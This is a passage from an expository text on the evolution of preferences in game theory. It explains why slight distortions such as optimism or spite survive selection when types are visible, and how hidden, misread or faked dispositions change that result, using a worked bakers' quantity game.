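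## Why almost every smooth game rewards some distortion

Each model so far pairs one game with one or two dispositions, and critics suspected that the results depended on choosing dispositions to suit the game. Heifetz and colleagues answered them in *What to maximize if you must* with a theorem that assumes very little about the form of the game or the dispositions. The theorem rests on the fact that a slight distortion can gain an agent more than it loses.

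### Why a slight distortion is nearly free

Take two undistorted players in equilibrium and give player $i$ a slight distortion. Her fitness changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \tau_i}(0,0) = \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial \tau_i} + \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial \tau_i}.$$

The first product is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. The direct effect is zero because an undistorted player has already chosen the action that maximizes her payoff, and near a smooth maximum a small change in her action barely lowers that payoff. The indirect effect need not be zero, since her opponent chose his action to maximize his own payoff, not hers.

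The bakers' game with $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$ fits this pattern. A slightly optimistic baker gained about 2.67 per unit of optimism, while her loss grew only with the square of her optimism. She gained because, for each unit, her rival baked 0.133 fewer loaves. Each loaf he withheld was worth 20 to her, since it raised her price by 0.5 on 40 loaves. At $\tau = 0.1$ the gain is more than a hundred times the loss. Some small distortion therefore raises a player's payoff whenever the indirect effect is not zero. If the effect is negative, a distortion in the opposite direction raises the payoff.

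When each player's action is a single number, the indirect effect breaks down further. A formula in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, by Heifetz and colleagues, amounts to

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \tau_i}(0,0) = \frac{1}{J}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 B_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial \tau_i}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 \pi_j}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_j},$$

where $J$ is positive if best replies change by less than the actions that prompt them. The distortion has to change what she wants to do, her changed action has to alter what he wants to do, and his response has to matter to her. For the bakers, the formula gives $1 \times (-0.5) \times (-20)/3.75 = 2.67$.

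The product does not depend on what the distortion is about. For example, some models of social status add a term $\tau\sigma(x_i - x_e)$ to the payoff, where $x_e$ is the average action in the population and $\sigma$ is a constant. One baker cannot noticeably move the average, so if $\sigma = 1$, a wish to bake more than the average baker adds $\tau$ to the perceived return on every loaf. Optimism does the same, so selection affects both in the same way.

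### Güth and Peleg's condition

Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive*, had already used this derivative to ask when a population of undistorted players can resist newcomers. They showed that, in symmetric games with visible types, it can do so only if the indirect effect is zero. This happens when either the opponent's action does not affect a player's success or the opponent does not react to the player's type. Earlier papers had reached the same conclusion in individual examples.

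In their illustration, two sellers offer complementary products and seller $i$ sells $1 - s_i - \alpha s_j$ units, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the prices and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1/2. A seller may also dislike the pollution her production causes, as if each unit sold cost her an extra $m$. Pure profit maximization can be stable only if $\alpha = 0$, when neither seller's price affects the other's sales.

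Güth and Peleg left open whether the surviving $m$ is positive, but their fitness function implies that it is. The function is the same as the bakers', with $a = 1$ and $b = \alpha$, so the stable level is $\alpha^2/(4 + 2\alpha - \alpha^2)$, or about 0.034 for $\alpha = 0.4$. Selection for profit alone favours a mild concern for the environment because a seller who dislikes polluting charges more, the other seller responds by charging less, and the lower price brings customers to both.

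Their condition is a static test, and they did not ask how many games pass it. Heifetz and colleagues took up both points.

### The theorem

The theorem covers two large populations, one for each role, so the players can be as different as a buyer and a seller. An action can have several components, such as a price and an advertising budget. Payoffs and distortions must be smooth, meaning three times continuously differentiable, and both populations must start with types of every degree in a range around zero. Heifetz and colleagues call a disposition unilaterally beneficial if some nonzero type has higher fitness than type zero against an undistorted opponent. They prove that for generic combinations of payoffs and dispositions:

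1. Each player's disposition is unilaterally beneficial.
2. The two populations do not both converge to zero distortion under any payoff-monotonic process whose growth rates are bounded and do not jump.

The second part follows from the first. Suppose both populations converged to zero distortion. Almost all opponents would then be nearly undistorted, so types close to the beneficial one would earn more than types close to zero. The former would keep growing relative to the latter, which contradicts convergence to zero.

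The proof extends to any finite number of players. It also applies to a player who hires a delegate with different preferences, because the opponent responds to the delegate in the same way.

### What "generic" means

The theorem has two versions. The first concerns families of games and dispositions described by finitely many parameters. In such a family, a property is "generic" if it holds on an open set of full measure.

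Full measure means that the exceptions have no volume. Each bakers' game, for instance, is a point in a strip with coordinates $a$ and $b$. Optimism brings an advantage except on the line $b = 0$, which has no area, so a point chosen at random from the strip has probability zero of lying on it. Open means that a game with the property keeps it if its payoffs and their derivatives change by a small enough amount. An analyst who has measured the payoffs slightly wrong can therefore still reach the right conclusion.

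The second version covers all smooth payoffs and dispositions, which no finite list of parameters can describe. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke explain in *Prevalence* that a space with infinitely many dimensions has no useful notion of volume. A ball in such a space contains infinitely many separate balls a quarter as wide. If equal balls have equal volume and the large ball has finite volume, each small ball must have zero volume. In the spaces mathematicians usually work with, countably many small balls cover everything, so the whole space would have zero volume too.

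Mathematicians often fall back on open and dense sets, which come arbitrarily close to every point but can still be tiny. For example, we can list all fractions between 0 and 1 and put an interval around each, making the first 0.005 long and each later one half as long as the one before. These intervals come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, but their total length is at most 0.01.

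Heifetz and colleagues use prevalence instead, which Hunt and his co-authors define using random nudges. A set of games is "shy" if there is a way to draw random nudges from a fixed, limited range so that, whatever the starting game, the nudged game has probability zero of being in the set. A property is prevalent if the games that lack it form a shy set. With finitely many dimensions, shy sets are exactly the sets with zero volume. In the second version of the theorem, both conclusions hold on an open, prevalent set of payoffs and dispositions.

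### How nudging the game proves it

The proof shows that a nudge can repair any game in which the indirect effect is zero. When actions are single numbers, four kinds of nudge are enough:

| Small term added | To what | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of a player's own action | Each player's payoff | Each equilibrium stands apart from any others and moves smoothly when payoffs change |
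| A multiple of $\tau_i x_i$ | Player $i$'s disposition | The distortion changes what $i$ wants to do |
| A multiple of $x_i x_j$ | The opponent's payoff | The opponent reacts to $i$'s action |
| A multiple of $x_j$ | Player $i$'s payoff | The opponent's reaction matters to $i$ |

The term in the last row doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Suppose smoke from a rival's oven drifts into a baker's shop and costs her $p$ for every loaf he bakes. She cannot reduce the smoke by changing her own output, so her best reply stays the same. But each loaf he doesn't bake is now worth $20 + p$ to her instead of 20. The indirect effect disappears only if $p$ is exactly −20, which would mean that his oven benefits her by 20 per loaf.

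Such coincidences are rare because they must satisfy more equations than there are unknowns. An equilibrium is a pair of actions that satisfies two equations, one for each player's optimum. An exception must also satisfy a third, which sets some part of the indirect effect to zero. Two lines in a plane usually cross at one point, but a third line rarely passes through that point, and if it does, a slight shift moves it off. Heifetz and colleagues use the transversality theorem from differential topology, which makes this argument precise for nonlinear equations in any number of dimensions.

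The first version requires the family of games to contain all these nudged games. The second version doesn't need this condition because the space of all smooth games already contains them. Its random nudges are drawn from the same terms.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem excludes one outcome, in which both populations become undistorted. One population could still do so if the other did not.

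The theorem also does not imply that the populations converge. Their mixtures of types could cycle forever, or several types, including realists, could coexist. In the 2003 working paper, Heifetz and colleagues contrast the general theorems, which "merely show" that the process cannot converge to undistorted types, with the optimism example, where a single positive type survives. They obtain that stronger result by adding assumptions under which selection eliminates dominated types round by round.

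The theorem also doesn't determine the size or direction of the distortion. The derivative at zero shows which direction of small distortion raises fitness against undistorted opponents, but not how far fitness keeps rising or what happens once opponents are distorted too. Under the additional assumptions, the surviving type has the same sign as the derivative. Even then, Heifetz and colleagues call the interpretation of the sign largely a matter of modelling conventions. Measuring pessimism instead of optimism would change the bakers' type from 5.26 to −5.26 without changing the number of loaves they bake.

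### Games in which realism holds its own

The formula for the indirect effect also points to possible exceptions, such as games in which the opponent's action does not affect the player's payoff. Besides isolated monopolists, Güth and Peleg mention competitive markets, where a seller's success does not depend on what any other individual seller does.

The opponent may instead have a dominant strategy, an action that is best for him whatever she does. Suppose that two factories on a lake each earn $(12 - x_i)x_i - 2x_j$, where the last term is the damage from the other's waste. Each does best by making 6 units whatever the other does, and when both do so, each earns 24. An owner who cares about the lake and makes 5 units earns only 23, because her neighbour still makes 6 and does her just as much damage. A similar exception arises if the opponent would react to her type but cannot find it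 out.

Two-player zero-sum games are exceptions for another reason. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a small change from his optimal action brings her nothing. Large distortions do not help her either. Against her opponent's original equilibrium action, she cannot earn more than her equilibrium payoff, and if he switches to a better reply, he gains and she loses. This argument fails with three players because a change in one opponent's action can benefit her at the other opponent's expense.

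The opposite case, in which both players receive the same payoff, is also an exception. An optimum for one player is then an optimum for the other, so the indirect effect is zero. If the players are at the best joint outcome, no distortion of any size can raise their payoffs.

Some distortions have no effect in any game. A baker who believes she earns twice what she does, however many loaves she bakes, still bakes the number that maximizes her real earnings.

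The argument about level ground doesn't apply at the edge of the strategy set. Suppose each baker's oven holds only 35 loaves. Realists want to bring roughly 41 but can bring only 35, and they earn 1,662.50 each. All optimists, and all pessimists down to $\tau = -12.5$, also fill their ovens and earn the same amount. Selection therefore favors none of these types over the others. The population may keep any mixture of them, but its members behave exactly like realists. Heifetz and colleagues note that if actions have several components and only some are at a limit, the analysis still applies to the others.

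Finally, the theorem relies on the assumption that a disposition does not directly reduce fitness. Güth and Peleg consider this unlikely for emotions such as anger, because producing adrenaline shortens life. If the direct loss of fitness is proportional to the strength of a distortion, it can cancel the indirect effect of even a very small distortion. For example, if each unit of optimism reduced a baker's fitness by 3, she would lose more than the 2.67 she gains, and realists could persist.

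### Finite, mixed and repeated games

If players choose from a short list of actions, a slight distortion usually changes nothing, as in the retaliation game, so an analyst can't use derivatives and has to compare whole ranges of types. Heifetz and colleagues cite a result by Eddie Dekel and colleagues on symmetric games with finitely many actions. If a symmetric equilibrium gives a lower payoff than the best symmetric outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of undistorted players is not stable.

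The argument does work in some finite games if both players randomize. Consider a worker who can work or shirk and an inspector who can check on her. She gets 2 if she works. If she shirks, she gets 3 when he does not check and 0 when he does. Checking lowers his payoff by 1, and catching her shirking raises it by 4. In equilibrium, she shirks a quarter of the time and he checks a third of the time, so each makes the other indifferent between their two options.

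Now suppose the worker feels guilt worth $g < 1$ when she shirks, and the inspector knows it. In the new equilibrium, he checks only $(1-g)/3$ of the time. She still shirks a quarter of the time, and her actual payoff rises from 2 to $2 + g/4$.

This fits the first version of the theorem. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the probabilities with which the players choose one of their two actions, every payoff function is a constant plus multiples of $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_i x_j$, the terms that the proof perturbs. It is less certain that real players would reach such an equilibrium, because the step-by-step adjustment that brought the two firms to 4 units each does not lead to it. If a game has no equilibrium without randomizing and the players cannot randomize, the theorem holds only because there is no equilibrium that could contradict it.

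Repeated games cause more difficulty. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes as equilibria. These equilibria lie arbitrarily close together, so we can't say definitively how play changes when a player becomes slightly more optimistic. The same distortion may help or harm, depending on which equilibrium follows. Heifetz and colleagues attribute this to the multiplicity of equilibria rather than to any inherent limitation of their argument. It is still a serious problem in practice, because people who deal with each other repeatedly have the best opportunity to learn each other's dispositions.

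### Whether real games are typical games

A property that holds for almost every game may still fail in most of the games people play, because those games are not a random sample of all smooth games. A sports league that awards each title to one team is close to a zero-sum game, a firm that pays a team a shared bonus creates something close to a game with a common payoff, and many farmers selling the same wheat form something close to a competitive market.

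A property could be prevalent among all games and still fail in every zero-sum game, every game with a common payoff and every symmetric game. Each of these classes is a proper subspace, and Hunt and colleagues point out that every proper subspace is shy. A subspace is a set that contains all sums and multiples of its members. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) notes that every compact subset of an infinite-dimensional space is also shy. One such subset contains all bakers' games with $a$ between 50 and 150 and $b$ between −0.9 and 0.9, so a prevalent property could fail in all of these games too.

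Direct calculation, not the theorem, shows that optimism is advantageous in the bakers' games except when $b = 0$. A game that belongs to a shy set may still reward distortion, but a theorem about almost every game can't establish whether it does.

Smooth games are themselves a negligible subset of continuous games. Hunt and colleagues show that almost every continuous function on an interval has no derivative at any point. Economists nevertheless have good reasons to use smooth payoff functions, so they already accept that realistic cases can be rare in this mathematical sense.

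A result in statistics gives a similar reason for caution. In *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*, Stinchcombe proves that standard regression methods, including splines and neural networks, can approximate only a shy set of functions at any given rate, however slow. Yet these methods work well in practice, presumably because the functions people want to estimate have special structure.

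Defining "almost every" within a narrower class of games answers part of this objection. Heifetz and colleagues report that, under a definition by Robert Anderson and William Zame, their result also holds within any convex set of games with pure-strategy equilibria. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two games in it. But they concede that restricting attention to such a set would be hard to justify. The first version of the theorem is often more useful, since an economist can check whether a particular family of games contains the required nudges. It does not apply to a family that is zero-sum by design, because the nudges would change one player's payoff without changing the other's.

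Real games are rarely exact exceptions, however. Team members care about their own workload as well as the shared bonus, and a large wheat farmer may have a slight influence on the price. Even a small departure of this kind can make the indirect effect nonzero, but the effect may then be too small to matter. The bakers' game shows how quickly it shrinks as $b$ approaches the exception at zero:

| $b$ | Gain per unit of optimism, near zero | Type that takes over | What two realists earn each | Most that an optimist can gain against a realist |
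|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.76 | 16.2 | 1,189 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 5.26 | 1,600 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2,268 | 0.014 |

At $b = 0.9$, the surviving bakers overestimate the starting price by 16%, and a single optimist among realists can raise her earnings by 7%. At $b = 0.1$, they overestimate it by about 0.25%, and the advantage that drives out realists is less than 0.001% of a baker's earnings. The model assumes infinitely large populations and no luck, so even this advantage eventually eliminates realists. In a town with 50 bakers, chance events such as a few rainy market days would matter more.

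## What happens when dispositions are hidden, misread or faked

Optimism helps a baker only because her rival reacts to it. Suppose instead that the bakers meet as strangers, bring their loaves to market once and part. Neither knows what the other believes about demand, but both know the average quantity $\bar{x}$ that bakers bring. A realist then brings $x_0 = (a - b\bar{x})/2$ loaves and earns $x_0^2$ on average. An optimist of type $\tau$ brings $\tau/2$ more and earns

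$$x_0^2 - \frac{\tau^2}{4}.$$

An optimist of type 5.26, the type that took over when $b = 0.5$ and types were visible, now loses 6.9 per encounter, as does a pessimist of type −5.26. The loss does not depend on the rest of the population, so realists have the highest average fitness in every population, and any payoff-monotonic process favours them.

Samuelson (2004) states the argument generally in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*. If all types face the same distribution of opponents' actions, the type that acts most like a payoff maximizer earns the highest payoff. He thought this so damaging to the indirect evolutionary approach that he left the approach out of a lecture about how evolution shapes preferences.

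The argument that selection eliminates hidden distortions holds only if every type meets the same mix of opponents and agents correctly anticipate how that mix will behave. Otherwise, these distortions can survive.

### Undistorted preferences or only equilibrium behaviour

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, study a society that splits into subgroups, whose members play a game among themselves. Individualistic preferences aim only at one's own material payoff. When types are hidden, these preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, so selection leads to them from any starting mixture. In essentially any standard environment they are at least locally stable, so they withstand a small invasion. When types are visible, concern for other people's payoffs can destabilize individualistic preferences. The working-paper version adds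 that this instability may be global if the subgroups are large enough.

The results for hidden types require a large number of subgroups, and the bakers' game suggests why. Let $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$, and suppose that one baker brings 41 loaves while everyone else brings 40. She earns 1,599 instead of 1,600, but her extra loaf reduces her rival's earnings from 1,600 to 1,580. If these two are the whole population, she earns more than he does and her type spreads. If there are 500 pairs, the other 999 bakers earn 1,599.98 on average, which is more than she earns, so her type declines. Harming a rival helps a type spread only if that rival is a noticeable share of the population it competes against, which is also why vengeful players could spread among strangers in Huck and Oechssler's small groups.

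In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (1997) study a population in which randomly matched individuals play a game whose payoffs are fitness. Each individual chooses the best action according to her own preferences. They prove that the distribution of actions in the population must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game.

In the bakers' game this amounts to selecting realists, because any degree of optimism changes the number of loaves. In other games, distorted preferences can produce equilibrium behaviour. The worker described earlier gets 2 for working and, in equilibrium, an average of 2 for shirking. A quarter of the workers could hate work so much that they always shirk, while the rest enjoy it so much that they never do. Inspectors who cannot tell them apart would see workers shirk a quarter of the time, as in the original equilibrium. Both kinds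 of worker would earn 2, although neither is trying to maximize her actual payoff.

Preferences can also survive because nobody has occasion to act on them, as with a hidden taste for retaliation when everybody shares. Ely and Yilankaya show that weak additional assumptions about evolution rule out these hidden retaliators by narrowing the outcome to perfect equilibrium, in which plans must remain best replies even if players occasionally make mistakes.

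### When like meets like

Now let types remain hidden but meet their own kind more often than chance would allow, perhaps because children settle near their parents. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, find that the stable preferences then mix self-interest with a form of morality. An individual with these preferences maximizes

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $y$ is the opponent's action. The second term is what she would earn if everyone acted as she does, and $\kappa$ is the weight she gives it.

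This formula has the same form as the fitness of a rare type under such matching. If members of the type meet one another a fraction $\kappa$ of the time, they earn $\pi(x,x)$ in those encounters and $\pi(x,y)$ in the rest. The stable weight is the index of assortativity, which is a type's chance of meeting its own kind minus other types' chance of meeting it. Samuelson calculates that this index is one half for siblings who each inherit their behaviour from one randomly chosen parent.

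Among bakers with $\kappa = 1/2$, each brings 36.4 loaves and earns 1,653, whereas selfish realists bring 40 and earn 1,600. A baker who holds back benefits even if her opponent can't detect her restraint, because that opponent is unusually likely to have inherited it too. In their survey, Alger and Weibull (2018) therefore restrict the evolutionary case for material self-interest to large, well-mixed populations in which preferences are private.

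### Types that opponents sometimes see

Most encounters probably fall somewhere between full visibility and none. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues let the bakers see each other's types in some encounters but not in a share $r$ of them. When types are hidden, the bakers play a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each best replies to what she expects given the known mixture of types. The population converges to

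$$\tau^* = \frac{2(1-r)b^2 a}{8 + 4b - 2b^2 - r b^3}.$$

The table gives the surviving type for $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$, and the most a single optimist could gain over a realist if everyone else were a realist.

| Share of encounters with hidden types, $r$ | Surviving optimism | Most that a single optimist can gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
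| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bias shrinks almost in proportion to visibility. An optimist among realists gains $2.67\tau$ and loses $0.249\tau^2$ when her type is visible, as before, but gains nothing and loses $0.25\tau^2$ when it is hidden. Because the loss barely changes, hiding types in half of the encounters halves the gain and therefore roughly halves the best degree of optimism. Her advantage over a realist shrinks with the square of visibility. With types visible in one encounter out of ten, the advantage is less than 0.005% of her earnings.

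In the retaliation game, a rare distortion can spread only if its visibility reaches a threshold. The bakers' game has no such threshold, because a baker can still gain at low visibility by being only slightly optimistic.

Proving convergence is harder than with visible types, because a rival who cannot see a baker's type reacts to the population average. The best type therefore also depends on that average, which keeps changing. With $r = 0.5$, the best type against an opponent of type $\tau_j$ is about $2.67 + 0.125\omega - 0.134\tau_j$, where $\omega$ is the average type. Heifetz and colleagues show that once selection has confined the types to some interval, the average must end up in or very near that interval. This rules out further types, and repeating the argument shrinks the interval to a point.

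### Types that opponents misread

Opponents may instead always see an agent's type, but imprecisely. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues let each baker observe her rival's type plus a random error. If the error has a fixed maximum size, the population does not converge to realism. In the working paper, they also show that if types start within a large enough bounded range, the population converges to the same degree of optimism as when types are fully visible.

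The limit on the error matters because it means that some signals can't come from a realist. Suppose the error is never larger than 2 in either direction, and a baker observes a signal of 3. She infers that her rival's type is between 1 and 5, which rules out a realist, and adjusts her output, however rare optimists are. Suppose instead that errors can be of any size, and that all but one baker in a million are realists. She would then attribute a signal of 3 to an unusually large error and ignore it. With unlimited errors, the rarer optimists are, the less an optimist can gain from her signal.

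Heifetz and colleagues prove this for one game. They do not extend their theorem about almost every smooth game to games in which players are uncertain about one another, because such games typically have a continuum of Bayesian equilibria, and nothing determines which one follows a slight distortion. Repeated games present the same obstacle.

The bakers avoid this problem because their game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium for any mixture of types. Heifetz and colleagues expect similar results in other games with a unique equilibrium, even if it is unique only when the population is almost undistorted. We don't know how many games meet this condition, so we can't say that noisy observation leaves distortions viable in *almost every* game.

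The kind of imperfection can also matter more than its amount. Suppose two partners each earn 1 if both use an old technology, 2 if both use a new one, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone uses the old technology until newcomers arrive who use the new one when they recognize each other. In one encounter out of 100, a signal fully reveals both partners' types. Two newcomers who recognize each other this way earn 2. In all other encounters, newcomers use the old technology and earn 1, so they never earn less than the established population and sometimes earn more.

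Now suppose every encounter produces a vague signal that raises the chance that a partner is a newcomer from 0.1% to only 0.2%. Trying the new technology would still almost always earn nothing, so newcomers use the old one. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proves a general version of this contrast. As Dekel and colleagues had found, rare but fully revealing signals can destabilize a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone is worse off. If signals are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often the signals arrive.

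### Learning as a substitute for seeing types

Opponents may not need to see an agent's disposition if they can see how the agent acts. Suppose a realist has brought 40 loaves to market every day, and an optimist of type 5.36 takes over the next stall and brings 42.7. He doesn't know why she brings that many, but his best reply is now 39.3. She responds with 42.9, and within another round or two they reach the equilibrium they would have played if he had known her type from the start. The same adjustment brought the two firms to 4 units each. It works only if the sellers meet repeatedly.

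The argument works better for tastes than for mistaken beliefs. A spiteful baker can watch her rival's quantities for years without becoming less spiteful. An optimist stays optimistic only if she learns about her rival's behaviour but not about demand, although she observes both in the same market.

Strangers who meet once cannot learn about each other in this way. They can learn how people behave on average, which is again the case of hidden types. But learning may stop before anyone's expectations are correct. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, shows that hidden altruism can then survive.

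Gamba uses a short version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass:

| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops on her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists, who maximize the sum of the two payoffs, always pass. Selfish players believe that others rarely do. A selfish first player who thinks the second will pass less than a third of the time stops immediately, and a selfish second player with a similar belief about the first player's last turn also stops. Neither finds out what would have happened if they had passed. Gamba calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone acts optimally given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs.

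If a fraction $q$ of the population is altruistic and everyone plays both roles equally often, an altruist earns $3q$ on average and a selfish player earns $0.5 + q$. Altruists therefore spread once they exceed a quarter of the population. Their advantage depends on selfish players being wrong about them. A selfish first player who passed to an altruist could earn 3 by stopping on her second turn, while an altruist in her place earns 2, so the result lasts only as long as selfish players don't experiment.

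### Faking a disposition

If a visible disposition benefits an agent because of how others respond to it, the agent could do even better by faking it. Samuelson raises this as an objection to the whole approach, arguing that wherever the surviving preferences differ from fitness, a mutant who mimicked them while caring only about material payoffs would have an advantage.

In the trust game, a partner who only looks conscientious wins trust as often as one with a conscience, but earns 1 instead of 0.5 by exploiting the first mover, so fakes become more common. Once more than half of the honest-looking partners are fakes, the first mover does better by trusting none of them, and looking honest no longer gives a partner any advantage.

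A disposition to retaliate survives mimicry a little better than a conscience does. Players who pretend to be retaliators, like maximizers whose type is hidden, do better than real retaliators only when a first mover grabs by mistake, so they spread slowly.

According to Heifetz and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu and Muhamet Yildiz argued essentially this in 2001: if players can display a disposition at no loss to themselves, opponents ignore the display, and behaviour converges to an equilibrium of the undistorted game. In the same year, Samuelson, as quoted by Gamba, called for observability to be "endogenously determined within the model", so that signals evolve along with preferences. In 2011, Arthur Robson and Samuelson repeated the call and concluded that the indirect evolutionary approach "leads to no new results" when preferences are unobservable.

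Heifetz and colleagues summarize a reply that Robert Frank had offered in the 1980s. Some signs of emotion are hard to fake because they come from automatic physical reactions, such as the blush that follows a lie. A mutant who could control these reactions might lie without being caught, but she would also react more slowly to predators and enemies.

Heifetz and colleagues add such a penalty to the bakers' game. Each baker inherits a true bias $\tau$ and a displayed bias $m$, and rivals see only the display. A gap between the two lowers her fitness by $c(m-\tau)^2$, so a larger $c$ means a heavier penalty for faking. Selection acts on both traits.

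Consider all the bakers who display the same $m$. Rivals treat them alike, so differences in their true bias affect only their costs. A true bias of $\tau$ costs $\tau^2/4$ through overbaking, as it does when types are hidden, plus $c(m-\tau)^2$ for the gap. The total is smallest at

$$\tau = \frac{4c}{1+4c}\,m.$$

If $c = 1$, the true bias settles at four fifths of the displayed one. Selection on the display itself then leads to these values for $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$:

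| Cost of faking, $c$ | Displayed bias | True bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.26 | 5.14 |
| 1 | 5.28 | 4.22 |
| 0.1 | 5.31 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 | 5.33 | 0.21 |

When $c$ falls, a given display of optimism becomes easier to fake, but rivals also react to it less. These two effects nearly cancel, so bakers display about as much optimism as before, though less of it is real. As $c$ approaches zero, they bake almost like realists, as Acemoglu and Yildiz predicted for signals that take no effort to send.

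Exaggeration ends up fooling nobody. When $c = 1$, rivals correctly infer a true bias of 4.22 from a display of 5.28. Yet each baker loses about 1.1 per encounter by exaggerating. She can't profitably stop, because rivals would also discount an honest display of 4.22 and take her for type 3.4.

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*. Individuals inherit a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. In some encounters, the more sophisticated individual can deceive the other about her preferences and intentions. In the rest, both observe each other's preferences. They find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under mild further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when what one player gains by deviating from it is smaller than the effective cost of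 deception, which theory cannot supply.

### How well people read strangers

Frank tested his claim with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each then played a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two, in private and for money, and predicted each partner's choice. Players cooperated 81% of the time when their partner expected them to. They defected 57% of the time when their partner expected defection, compared with 26% of the time overall.

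These figures imply that players identified about 40% of defections in advance and wrongly expected about 11% of cooperative choices to be defections, which is much better than chance. Suppose first movers in the trust game judged partners this accurately and trusted only those who seemed trustworthy. A partner with a conscience would be trusted 89% of the time and average about 0.45. One without a conscience would be trusted 60% of the time but would average 0.60, because exploiting trust yields twice as much as rewarding it. The partner with a conscience would average more only if exploitation yielded less than about one and a half times as much as rewarding.

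The experiment may also overstate how well people read character. Two players who got on well during the conversation might both decide to cooperate and expect the same of each other, however they behave with other people. A later study by Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) gives some support to this explanation. After a short face-to-face meeting, people predicted each other's choices better than chance if they had known a prisoner's dilemma was coming, but not if the game was a surprise. Participants who know about the game can discuss it or watch how a partner reacts to the prospect of it, so their accuracy need not come from recognizing a lasting disposition.

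Appearance alone seems to reveal less. In 2013, Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt found that people could not accurately predict from photographs of men's faces how trustworthy the men had been in an experimental game. So for strangers who never talk, the model with hidden types is probably more accurate than the one with visible types.

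## Which distortions survive when many kinds compete

With $b = 0.5$, the stable type among bakers who differ only in optimism is $\tau = 5.26$. Among bakers who differ only in their concern for others, it is mild spite, $s = -0.2$. Real people can differ in both ways at once. Suppose a baker maximizes $\pi_i + \tau_i x_i + s_i\pi_j$, so that her best reply is

$$x_i = \frac{a + \tau_i - b(1+s_i)x_j}{2}.$$

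Her optimism shifts her quantity whatever her rival does, while her concern for him changes how strongly she reacts to his quantity. If she joins a population of identical residents, they respond to her quantity along their own best-reply line. She can't earn more than they do if the quantity they already bring is the most profitable point on that line, which requires

$$x = \frac{a}{2 + b - b^2(1+s)/2}.$$

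For every $s$ there is a $\tau$ that makes residents bring exactly this quantity. Here are five such populations for $a = 100$:

| Concern for the rival, $s$ | Optimism, $\tau$ | Loaves each | Earnings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 42.6 | 1,539 |
| 0 | 5.3 | 42.1 | 1,551 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 41.7 | 1,563 |
| −1 | −20 | 40 | 1,600 |
| −5 | −100 | 33.3 | 1,667 |

The second and third rows are the populations from the one-trait models. Bakers in the fourth row ignore their rivals and always bring 40 loaves. The absurd-looking numbers in the last row describe bakers who aim to bring exactly as many loaves as their rival. Two of these bakers can settle on any common quantity, and the table shows the result when they settle on the most profitable one.

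Whichever row the residents come from, an entrant who meets a resident earns no more than residents earn from one another. These meetings therefore don't determine which row the population ends up in, though what entrants earn from one another can.

### The secret handshake

Suppose a few matchers join a population of optimists. A matcher who meets an optimist brings 42.1 loaves, because the optimist does, and earns 1,551, the same as optimists earn with each other. When two matchers meet, they can each bring 33.3 loaves and earn 1,667. If matchers are 1% of the population, they average 1,552.4 and the optimists average 1,551.2. The advantage grows as matchers become more common, so they take over.

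*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes a mutant that carries a signal that does not lower its payoff. The mutant acts like the residents when it meets anyone without the signal, and plays a better equilibrium with anyone who has it. Economists call this the secret handshake. It allows such mutants to invade a population stuck in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game.

Robson found that in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the handshake improves outcomes only temporarily. The bakers' game shows why a signal alone is not enough. If bakers with a badge bring 33.3 loaves whenever their rival also wears one, a cheat can wear a badge, bring 41.7 loaves and earn 1,736. Matchers are safer because they respond to what their rival will do. When a realist joins them, she and her matcher rival each bring 40 loaves, and she earns only 1,600.

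### When any preference may appear

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalized this argument in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They study symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions and allow players to randomize. A type can be any utility function over the two players' actions, including indifference to everything. Each player sees the opponent's type with probability $p$ and otherwise learns nothing about it.

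A population is stable if all its types earn the same and if, after a small group of newcomers arrives, no newcomer earns more than the residents in any equilibrium where play stays close to what it was. Two matchers among the optimists could settle on 42.1 loaves and gain nothing, but the optimists are unstable because the matchers could also settle on 33.3 and earn more.

Researchers handle multiple equilibria in different ways. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* leaves the direction of selection open when different equilibria favour different types.

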